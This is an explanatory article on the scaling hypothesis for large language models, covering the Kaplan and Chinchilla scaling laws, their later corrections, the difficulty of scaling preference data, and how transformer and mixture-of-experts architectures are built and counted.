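# The scaling hypothesis for large language models, and whether it extends to preference data

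## What does the scaling hypothesis claim?

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that language models improve mainly because developers train the same simple design with more parameters, more text and more computation. On this view, new design ideas also help, but less than scale does. The hypothesis drew wide attention in 2020, after the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with more than a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor GPT-2. Large investments now depend on the hypothesis. *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (Interrante-Grant, Varela-Rosa and colleagues, 2025) describes leading companies investing billions of dollars in supercomputers to train larger models on larger datasets.

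### How developers make a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. One of these tokens is added to the text, and the model predicts again from the longer text. Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that the model produces a whole answer by repeating this step. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training. Modern models have billions to trillions of parameters.

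Pre-training is the first stage and usually the longest. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text and, at each position, compares its prediction with the token that actually follows. The error is measured by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the true next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Training adjusts every parameter in small steps to reduce the average loss over many tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answer to every prediction. The average loss cannot fall to zero, because even a perfect reader could not always know the next word.

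A pre-trained model continues text, which is different from answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In *Large Language Models*, Türkoğlu (2026) describes a common sequence in which the developer first trains the model on good answers written by people, then on people's judgements of the model's own answers. Those judgements often take the form of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. Developers use large sets of these pairs to make the model more likely to give the kind of response people choose.

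Post-training can matter more than size. In OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with post-training, human raters preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Post-training the largest InstructGPT models also took less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3, though that figure leaves out the cost of the human labels.

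Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that pre-training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, called FLOPs. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, which brings the total to six.

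GPT-3 illustrates the rule. OpenAI reported 175 billion parameters and 3,640 petaflop/s-days of training. A petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so the total was about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing that by 6 × 175 billion gives about 300 billion tokens. A single machine running at one petaflop per second would have needed almost ten years. Developers therefore run the work in parallel on many accelerators, which are chips built for neural network arithmetic, usually GPUs or TPUs.

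### The strong form, the weak form and their forerunners

Gwern Branwen set out the hypothesis in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), in the months after GPT-3 appeared. In his strong version, researchers must first find a design that they can enlarge and apply fairly uniformly, after which they can "simply train ever larger NNs and ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally" (NNs are neural networks). He argues that this happens because sophisticated behaviour is the easiest way for a large network to do well on all of its tasks and data together. Branwen considered self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates the tokens of a text to one another, to be such a design.

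Branwen attributes the weak form to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. On this account, general intelligence needs many different algorithms, something like one for each module of a mammalian brain. Each will be large and expensive and will improve with scale, but researchers still have to invent and tune them piece by piece. Computation helps researchers find these algorithms, whereas in the strong form it produces the abilities itself. Both the label and the attribution are Branwen's, based on his reading, as an outsider, of how DeepMind chose its projects.

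Both forms had forerunners. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his examples of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped in the short run, but simpler methods that used far more computation later outperformed those programs. His argument is historical, includes no measurements, and concerns search as much as learning.

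Two years earlier, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had measured how error changes with the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). They shuffled each dataset, cut it into slices that roughly doubled in size, trained models on each slice and scored them all on the same held-out examples. In every field the error followed a power law, which means that each doubling of the data cut the error by the same proportion. The exponents lay between −0.07 and −0.35, so a doubling removed between 5% and 22% of the error, where earlier theory had predicted 29% or more. Better model designs lowered the error but did not make it fall faster as data was added.

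### Three claims under one name

People who say that "scaling works" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that loss falls predictably with scale. Researchers can test this by fitting a curve to the losses from small training runs and checking whether a larger run's loss falls on the curve. Kaplan and colleagues did this for transformers, and their fitted equations, called scaling laws, made the claim precise.

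A bolder claim is that useful abilities follow from lower loss. Branwen calls his argument for this the pretraining thesis. A model that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits to encode each one. Learning how often each letter occurs lowers this to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, whole sentences start to make sense. The errors that remain are rare and hard to fix. In "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things", for example, a model that chose between "he" and "she" at random would lose less than 0.02 bits per character on average, yet no human reader would miss the mistake. People reach about 0.7 bits per character. According to the argument, a model must get causes, motives and logic right to close the remaining gap, because those are the errors it has left.

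Branwen had long found this unconvincing. He wrote that there might not be enough text, or that models might keep absorbing surface facts without ever learning the deeper regularities. GPT-3 changed his mind, but he granted that, as far as he knew, nobody had predicted quantitatively where its new abilities would appear, and that the standard benchmarks of the time gave little hint of them. Kaplan and colleagues also left open whether further improvements in loss would carry over to real language tasks. Later researchers measure the link between loss and task performance separately. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which draws on more than 500 trained models, first predicts a form of loss from model size and tokens, then fits a second relation from that loss to accuracy on tasks.

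The boldest claim, known as the strong scaling hypothesis, is that scale alone is enough for general intelligence. No experiment has tested it so far, because it concerns models larger than any yet trained. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, offer a reason to doubt it. A program for chess or Go can produce new knowledge by playing against itself, so it keeps improving with more computation, but a language model's knowledge has to come from sources that people made. Those sources do not cover everything, and more computation cannot make up for what they lack. This objection is strong against training on human text, but weaker where an automatic check can score the model's attempts, because such training is closer to playing a game.

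A reader can accept that loss falls predictably and still reject all the later claims. For language models, the hypothesis is that scale is the main source of their improvement, which does not depend on any view about general intelligence.

### Why growth in inputs is not a test

The popular argument for the hypothesis is that scale seems to explain why large language models have improved so much. Nearly all of them consist of one block of layers repeated many times, so the design looks simple and stable. As the models improved, the clusters that train them grew to many thousands of linked accelerators, and the training corpora to tens of trillions of tokens. Wolfe, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who called huge networks trained on huge datasets "the driver of all progress we see today". Lai, Liu and colleagues, in *A Survey of Post-Training Scaling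 in Large Language Models*, also credit the success of language models mainly to the scaling law.

But all three facts describe what developers put into their models. They show that companies believed in scale and could pay for it. If the same companies also cleaned their data, tuned their training methods and added post-training, these facts would not show whether scale or one of the other changes improved the models most.

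Rogers and Luccioni illustrate the point with two Google models. BERT, from 2018, had 340 million parameters and trained on about 3.3 billion tokens; PaLM, from 2022, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens. Accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 70.1% to 95.7%. But parameters and data both grew, the architecture and training set-up changed, and some of the test may have leaked into PaLM's training text, so we can't tell from this comparison which change was responsible. A larger, cleaner and more varied corpus also contains more knowledge, so an improvement that seems to come from scale may come from the content of the new text.

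Post-training also makes it harder to tell how much of a model's improvement comes from scale. Wolfe points out that InstructGPT started from GPT-3, so larger pre-training can explain little of its gains. Outsiders often cannot check what else changed between one model and the next because companies publish very little about how they run large training jobs, as Interrante-Grant and colleagues complain.

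A test of the scaling hypothesis has to vary scale while holding other things fixed. Hestness and colleagues did this for data by cutting slices of different sizes from a shuffled dataset, so that a larger slice held more of the same material. Kaplan and colleagues varied the number of parameters on a single corpus. When they instead kept the parameter count fixed and changed the model's depth and width, the loss moved by only a few per cent. DeepMind held total computation fixed in a comparison that Türkoğlu summarises. Its model Chinchilla was a quarter the size of its earlier model Gopher and was trained on more text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while Gopher scored 60.0% despite having more parameters.

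To show that scale is the main source of improvement, a researcher also has to know how much a better design or better data would have helped at the same scale, and that gain can be large. On the shallowest curve that Hestness and colleagues measured, a new design that lowers the error by 10% helps as much as training on four and a half times the data. A shallow power law is good evidence that scale helps, but it also means that matching an improvement from another source takes a large increase in scale.

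### Why preference data is a hard case

People write the text used in pre-training for their own reasons, and each next token serves as a label without any annotation, whereas preference data require someone to read two responses and choose one. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *WorldPM* that scaling laws extend to preference modelling, but they name the limited supply of manual annotation as a key obstacle and use votes on public forums to get around it. A small number of comparisons limits how much any method can gain from them, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a formula for this limit in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

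Quality is harder to keep constant in preference data than in text. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, the pairs from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for specialists, gave better results on every benchmark than those from Reddit or Quora. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a pool of almost all the popular public preference datasets did no better than its own curated mixture. A label also reflects the views of the person who gave it, and InstructGPT relied on about 40 people, most of them English speakers. A researcher can still measure the value of more pairs of the same kind by shuffling one preference dataset and training on growing slices of it, the method Hestness and colleagues used. But a developer who wants ten times as many pairs usually has to find new annotators, new prompts or a machine to do the judging,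 which changes the kind of data as well as the amount.

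## How does error fall as size, text and computation grow?

Because pre-training text needs no labels, researchers can train hundreds of models on different amounts of it and measure how the loss changes with scale. They find that the loss falls smoothly, and that each further reduction takes many times more resources than the one before.

### How researchers run a scaling experiment

Researchers build one design, usually a transformer, in a range of sizes. They train each size on several amounts of text and record the loss on text kept out of training. They plot the loss against the quantity they varied on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor. A power law appears as a straight line, and the exponent is its slope. Extending the line predicts the loss of a model that nobody has trained. Researchers can check the prediction by training that model or,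 without further training, by leaving their largest runs out of the fit and seeing how closely the line predicts their loss.

The small training runs have to be well tuned. Developers choose a learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and a batch size, which is the amount of text used in each step. If these settings suit large models better than small ones, the small models have higher error than they should, and the fitted line of error against size is too steep.

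### The curves of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They varied one quantity at a time and kept the others large enough not to limit performance. For computation, they used the best model size for each budget. Loss fell as a power law in model size, text and computation, with a small exponent in each case.

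| Quantity | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Tokens | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Computation | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

In the last row, ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by 11%, but needs ten times as much extra computation as the previous increase. At this rate, halving the loss would take about a million times the computation.

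Kaplan and colleagues also found that the best model size grows as computation to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the computation should train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much text. Developers followed this advice. By 2022 they had built models with as many as 530 billion parameters, but they still trained most large models on about 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

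### The Chinchilla rule

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) reports experiments at nine fixed budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each budget, models of many sizes were trained on as many tokens as the computation allowed. A model that is too small cannot make full use of the text, and one that is too large sees too little of it, so the loss at each budget was lowest at an intermediate size. This best size grew as computation to the power 0.49. A second method, which used whole training curves to find the lowest loss any model had reached at each amount of computation, gave an exponent of 0.50.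 Both results imply that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate.

Their third analysis fits one equation to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In the equation L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the finite amount of text. A and B set how large these two terms are, while the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

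The best division of a budget follows from this equation in a few steps. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a budget of C FLOP fixes the text once the developer has chosen the size: D = C/(6N). Putting this into the equation leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N makes the middle term smaller and the last term bigger. The loss is lowest where these two effects cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying through by N gives

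αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, at the best division, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)). If α and β are about equal, a and b are both about one half. Size and text then grow together, and the number of tokens per parameter stays the same at every budget.

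### The corrected constants and a worked example

The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two analyses in the same work implied about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. To investigate this mismatch, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original runs from a published chart. Each dot's position gave the model's size and computation, and its colour gave the loss.

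Besiroglu and colleagues found two mistakes. The program that searched for the best constants had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made it stop too early; one of the original lead authors confirmed this. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the text term by 13% at 100 billion tokens. The early stop also explains the suspiciously narrow range that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for a, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit is E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. It also implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which removes the conflict.

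DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had a training budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing this by 6 gives 9.6 × 10^22. With the corrected constants, a is 0.513 and G is 0.12, so the best model for this budget has about 72 billion parameters. Dividing 9.6 × 10^22 by that number gives 1.33 trillion tokens, or about 18 per parameter. The predicted loss is 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the equation gives 1.82 + 0.05 + 0.13, or 2.00. Compared with the best model, Gopher's larger size lowers the predicted loss by 0.03, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by 0.05.

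DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same computing budget as Gopher. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large public collection of documents. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that some of those documents may have been in the training text, a greater risk for Chinchilla because it saw more text. Chinchilla also used a different optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the parameters, and kept a more precise copy of those parameters. In a smaller trial these changes alone lowered the loss, so the division of the budget doesn't explain all of Chinchilla's improvement. In a cleaner comparison, the team used 10^21 FLOP to train each of two models, one with 4.7 billion parameters, the size that Kaplan's rule recommends, and one with 2.8 billion, close to their own recommendation.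 The smaller model reached the lower loss.

### Why the two rules disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate. Developers usually lower this rate gradually during training, and Kaplan's team had planned the same long decline for every model. When training stopped early, the rate had barely started to fall, so the loss was higher than it needed to be. This made short training runs look less effective than they are.

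Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first copied the 2020 set-up on a newer collection of web text and found that the best size grew as computation to the power 0.84. That is close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had before they corrected for batch size and arrived at 0.73. Then they changed one thing at a time:

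- Kaplan's team had left the model's last layer out of their count of computation. In the smallest models this missed about 90% of the work. Counting it lowered the exponent to 0.71.
- The learning rate starts near zero and rises during a warm-up. Kaplan's team used the same warm-up for every model, and for small models it lasted longer than the best training run. Shortening it lowered the exponent to 0.60.
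- Matching the decline in the learning rate to the length of each run lowered it only to 0.57.
- Tuning the batch size, learning rate and one other optimiser setting for each model size brought it to 0.50, the Chinchilla value, even though the learning rate in these runs did not decline at all.

The DeepMind team had the better rule, but its explanation for the disagreement was mostly wrong. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion, mainly by calculation and simulation. It uses the Chinchilla equation to simulate training curves for models of the sizes in Kaplan's study, then leaves out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers, as Kaplan's team had done. The simulated exponent is close to 0.73. Embeddings make up a much larger share of small models than of large ones, so leaving them out changes the slope of the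 line.

Errors that are proportionally the same at every model size do much less harm. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula, but the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stays near 20 whichever counts they use. When they instead added a fixed number of parameters to every model's count, the best ratio changed with the compute budget.

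The 2020 rule also shows that a close fit can mislead. In Porian and colleagues' copy of the original set-up, a power law explained 99.9% of the variation in the best model size, but its exponent was wrong. The mistakes grew steadily as models got smaller, so they changed the slope of the line but left it straight.

### What the remaining loss means

E is the unpredictability of text that even a perfect model could not remove. Researchers cannot measure E directly, so they estimate it from where the fitted curve would level off. The estimate therefore depends on the other constants and on the text. It was 1.69 in the original Chinchilla fit and 1.82 in the corrected one.

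The curves of 2020 had no such term, although Kaplan and colleagues knew that they would have to flatten and calculated where their laws would contradict each other. Under their rule, the amount of text grew so slowly that the loss predicted from computation would eventually drop below the lowest loss they thought possible with that much text. They estimated that this would happen at around 10^12 parameters and 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Training Gopher had already taken two thirds of that computation. The Chinchilla equation avoids the contradiction because it gives the loss for every combination of model size and text in a single formula.

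In the corrected equation, proportional gains apply only to the part of the loss above E. When a developer divides the budget in the best way, that part follows a power law, shrinking in inverse proportion to computation raised to the power 0.178. Ten times the computation therefore removes about a third of it. Halving it takes about 49 times the computation, and halving it again takes about 2,400 times the original amount. In the worked example, the part above E is only about 0.16, so ten times Gopher's budget would lower the total loss from 1.97 to 1.92, less than 3%. On the 2020 curve, the same increase would lower the loss by 11%. A small change in loss can still greatly affect what a model can do, but the equation does not measure that.

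If only model size or only the amount of text grows, the error levels off at a higher value than if both grow. According to the corrected equation, the error of a model with 70 billion parameters could never fall below about 1.90, however much text it was trained on, because the A/N^α term would not change.

### How far the curves hold

Chinchilla's compute budget was about 190 times the largest one in DeepMind's fixed-budget experiments, so the prediction extrapolated far beyond them. But Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at that scale and none in between. They also found that the line curved slightly, because fitting the smallest, middle and largest runs separately gave different slopes. This suggests that the best models at very large budgets may be smaller than the rule predicts.

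The constants also change from one study to the next. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla equation to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, trained on a newer text collection. The last two rows below apply each set of constants to Gopher's budget.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
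|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.35 |
| α (size) | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| β (text) | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| a (growth of best size) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Best size | 40 billion | 72 billion | 101 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 59 | 18 | 9 |

The values of E are not strictly comparable, because text collections differ in how unpredictable they are. The last column is a very long extrapolation from small models, and its constants have wide margins of error. Even so, three fits of the same equation give estimates that differ more than sixfold for how much text a model with Gopher's budget needs, which is a good reason to treat "20 tokens per parameter" as a rule of thumb.

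The equation itself may be part of the problem. Because it adds the size term to the text term, doubling the text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a huge one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a study from Meta, checked this against 404 training runs by another team and found that larger models gain more from extra text. They propose raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

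L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla equation. With any other value, the effect of size on error depends on the amount of text, and vice versa, as in the equation Kaplan and colleagues used to combine the two.

Both equations were accurate to within 1% inside the range of the runs used to fit them. To test them outside that range, Videau and colleagues fitted each equation to their own smaller runs, then predicted the loss of three runs of about 10^22 FLOP. The Chinchilla equation missed by 5.2% on average and the new one by 0.7%. A 5% error is large, because ten times the computation lowers the loss by less than 3% in the worked example. When they fitted only the runs that used the least computation, the errors were 14.6% and 1.2%. On the other team's data, however, the new equation was barely more accurate for the runs furthest from the fitted range (2.3% against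 2.5%). The three 10^22 FLOP runs are also too few to settle the matter, and each used about a sixtieth of the computation that went into Chinchilla.

The choice of equation matters more for planning than these percentages suggest. Videau and colleagues calculate that, at the compute budgets of the largest current models, the two equations differ a hundredfold in the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Schaeffer and colleagues' reassuring result does not address this difference, because they changed the parameter counts but kept the Chinchilla equation throughout.

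Scaling laws for mixture-of-experts models need another variable. Each token uses only a few of the model's many feed-forward networks, called experts, so the total number of parameters no longer determines the computation per token. Hoffmann and colleagues describe an early law by Clark and colleagues (2022) that predicts the loss from the model's size and the number of experts, with extra experts helping less as the model grows. But Clark's team trained every model on the same number of tokens, as Kaplan's team had, and Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that this understated the benefit of extra experts. Finding the best way to divide a computing budget for these models requires varying the amount of text as well as the model's size and the number of experts.

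### Why the curves might be power laws

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory for any of their laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them. Five years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls the reason for the power law unclear. Standard theory offers only rough guidance. Hoffmann and colleagues note that the size term should shrink as 1/√N for simple two-layer networks, and that the text term can't shrink faster than 1/√D. Both of their fitted exponents were well below the one half that these rates imply.

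The geometry of the data may explain why error falls as a power law. If texts differ in d independent ways, a model with N parameters can divide the space of texts into roughly N regions, each about N^(−1/d) across, and its error shrinks as the regions do. The power law's exponent gets smaller as d gets larger, so complicated data would give the shallow curves that researchers see. In principle, researchers can test this by estimating d for a dataset and comparing the predicted exponent with the measured one. Some of this work explains how squared error falls, but *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* points out that such results are hard to carry over to the loss that language models use.

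Another explanation treats language as a long list of separate skills, some needed far more often than others. If models learn the common skills first, and skill frequency falls as a power law from the most common skill to the rarest, then the remaining error also follows a power law. This theory can be tested, because it predicts that the loss on any one kind of token should drop fairly suddenly when the model learns the relevant skill, even though the average loss over all tokens falls smoothly.

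The superposition theory concerns how models store what they learn. A model's width is the number of values it uses to represent each token. The model has to represent far more features of text than that, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. For features that point in random directions, the average interference is inversely proportional to the width. If this interference causes most of the avoidable error, the loss above E should fall at the same rate. Developers usually make models deeper as they make them wider, so the number of parameters grows roughly as the cube of the width. The theory then predicts an exponent of about one third for size, close to the 0.34 and 0.35 of the two Chinchilla fits. It also implies that a wider model should beat a narrower one with the same number of parameters, which is hard to reconcile with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that shape makes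 little difference.

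## Why can a language model grow by repeating one block?

A transformer repeats one block of layers, so Kaplan and colleagues could easily vary its depth and width. In the popular argument for the scaling hypothesis, this repetition implies that design matters little.

### What one block does

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system. Before the first block, the model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vector's length is the model's width, which was 512 in the standard version. Each block takes in one vector per token and puts out one vector per token, using attention and then a feed-forward network.

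Attention moves information between tokens. The block multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. To set how much token i draws on token j, it multiplies the query of i by the key of j, entry by entry, and adds up the results. It divides this score by the square root of the key's length d, because longer keys tend to produce larger scores, and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The result for token i is the weighted average of the values v:

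output of i = Σ w_ij × v_j, where w_ij is proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d)

In the sentence about Janelle and her ice cream, a large weight between "she" and "Janelle" would add information about the name to the pronoun's vector. Language models give every later token a weight of zero so that they can't copy the token they have to predict. A single average mixes different relations, so each block runs several smaller attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and a fourth matrix combines their results. The standard model of 2017 had 8 heads per block, and GPT-3 has 96.

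The feed-forward network handles each token separately. One matrix expands the token's vector to four times its length, a simple function sets negative numbers to zero, and another matrix shrinks the vector back to its original length. All tokens within a block pass through the same two matrices, but each block has its own pair.

Attention and the feed-forward network each compute a correction to the vector, which a residual connection adds to their input. Normalisation rescales the vector's entries so that they stay in a similar range from block to block. After the last block, the model turns each vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

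### Stacking blocks and training them in parallel

A residual connection can only add vectors of the same length, so Vaswani and colleagues gave every part of the block the same output width. The output of any block can therefore serve as the input of another, and a developer can make the model deeper by changing one number in the program. OpenAI built its GPT-3 family this way. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) lists eight models, from 12 blocks with a width of 768 to 96 blocks with a width of 12,288.

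Deep stacks used to be hard to train. Training sends an error signal from the last block back to the first to work out how to correct the parameters, and this signal can fade or explode on the way. *A Practical Survey on Faster and Lighter Transformers* (2021) explains that residual connections give the signal a direct path through the network, which makes very deep networks more stable.

Developers can stack other kinds of layer too, so stacking alone doesn't explain why the transformer took over. Before 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, often LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a memory as it goes, so it can't process the thousandth token until it has processed the 999 before it. During training, a transformer has the whole text from the start, and each block can process all the tokens at once. The number of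 sequential steps therefore depends on the number of blocks, not on the length of the text. Most of the work is multiplying large matrices, which is what accelerators do best. A transformer can also read a prompt in parallel, but it still writes one token at a time.

The drawback is that attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. According to Kaplan and colleagues' formula, these comparisons take as much computation as everything else in the blocks once the number of tokens reaches 12 times the model's width, which is about 147,000 tokens for a model as wide as GPT-3.

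Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model for three and a half days on eight GPUs. It scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, where the best earlier result, from a combination of several models, was 26.4. They estimated that their model also used less than a third as much computation as that combination.

### Counting the parameters

Almost all of a block's parameters are in its matrices, so their number follows from the width d:

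- Attention has four matrices of d × d (query, key, value and output), which makes 4d².
- The feed-forward network has one matrix of d × 4d and one of 4d × d, which makes 8d².

One block therefore has about 12d² parameters, and the whole stack has

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

where each block counts as one layer. Doubling the number of blocks doubles the size of the model, and doubling the width quadruples it. For GPT-3 the formula gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 173.9 billion. The table that holds a vector for each of about 50,000 tokens adds another 0.6 billion, which brings the total close to the 175 billion that OpenAI reported.

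The formula is less accurate for small models, where the token table is a large share of the total. It gives 85 million parameters for the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 125 million. For the smallest network that Porian and colleagues trained, with 3 blocks and a width of 96, it counts only 0.33 million of the 5.2 million parameters.

### Mixture of experts

In a dense model such as GPT-3, every token uses all the parameters in the blocks. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network in most blocks with a set of networks called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 671 billion parameters that uses about 37 billion of them for each token.

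Each expert block in DeepSeek-V3 has one shared expert, which every token uses, and 256 others, of which each token uses only a few. Each of these 256 has a learned vector. The block takes the dot product of that vector and the token's vector, then converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. It selects the experts with the highest scores, rescales those scores to sum to one and uses them to weight the experts' outputs before adding them together. The published parameter counts imply that each token uses about nine experts per block, including the shared one.

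Without correction, such a system can send most tokens to a few experts, so the rest hardly learn. Earlier designs added a penalty to the loss when experts were used unevenly, but a large penalty makes the model's predictions worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the block chooses. After every training step, the program lowers the bonus for overused experts and raises it for underused ones.

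By the rule of six operations per parameter, training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 220 billion FLOP per token. A dense model of the same total size would need about 4 trillion, or 18 times as much. The design does not save memory, though. According to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025), the parameters alone take up about 1,250 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The experts also sit on different chips, so tokens have to move between chips. NVIDIA, which sells both the chips and the links between them, writes that frontier pre-training has converged on mixture of experts.

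The next table compares two dense models with two that use experts. *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026), a study of chip design, gives the shape of DeepSeek-V2. The model's parameter count per token is calculated from that shape and excludes the vocabulary.

| Model | Type | Blocks | Width | 12 × blocks × width² | Total parameters | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
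| GPT-3 Small (2020) | dense | 12 | 768 | 85 million | 125 million | all |
| GPT-3 (2020) | dense | 96 | 12,288 | 174 billion | 175 billion | all |
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | experts | 60 | 5,120 | 19 billion | 236 billion | about 20 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | experts | 61 | 7,168 | 38 billion | 671 billion | about 37 billion |

For the DeepSeek models, the formula underestimates the total number of parameters by a factor of more than ten, but comes close to the number each token uses. This is because DeepSeek sized the experts so that those used by one token are together about as large as an ordinary feed-forward network. Each token therefore passes through a narrower and shallower network in DeepSeek-V3 than in GPT-3, although DeepSeek-V3 has almost four times as many parameters.

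### What has changed inside the block since 2017

The 2017 transformer had one stack of blocks to read the source sentence and another to write the translation. GPT-style models keep a single stack that reads and writes. Developers have also replaced most of the smaller parts:

- **Position.** Attention by itself ignores word order. The 2017 model added a pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector before the first block. Many newer models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position.
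- **Normalisation.** Newer blocks normalise the vector before attention and before the feed-forward network, where the 2017 model did so after each addition. They often use a simpler formula as well.
- **Feed-forward network.** Many models add a third matrix, whose output controls how much of the expanded vector passes through.
- **Attention.** While it writes, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid computing them again. DeepSeek's models store a compressed version. In DeepSeek-V2 this takes 576 numbers per token in each block, where ordinary attention with the same heads would take 32,768.

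The overall plan is the same as in 2017, though details have changed. Attention alternates with a feed-forward network, each adds its result to a vector of constant width, and the block repeats. DeepSeek describes the basic architecture of its third version, which includes mixture-of-experts layers, as "still within the Transformer" framework.

### Depth against width

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether shape matters by trading depth for width while holding 12 × layers × width² roughly constant. A model with 6 blocks and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 blocks and a width of 1,600. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. Only models with a single block or extreme proportions clearly departed from the common curve.

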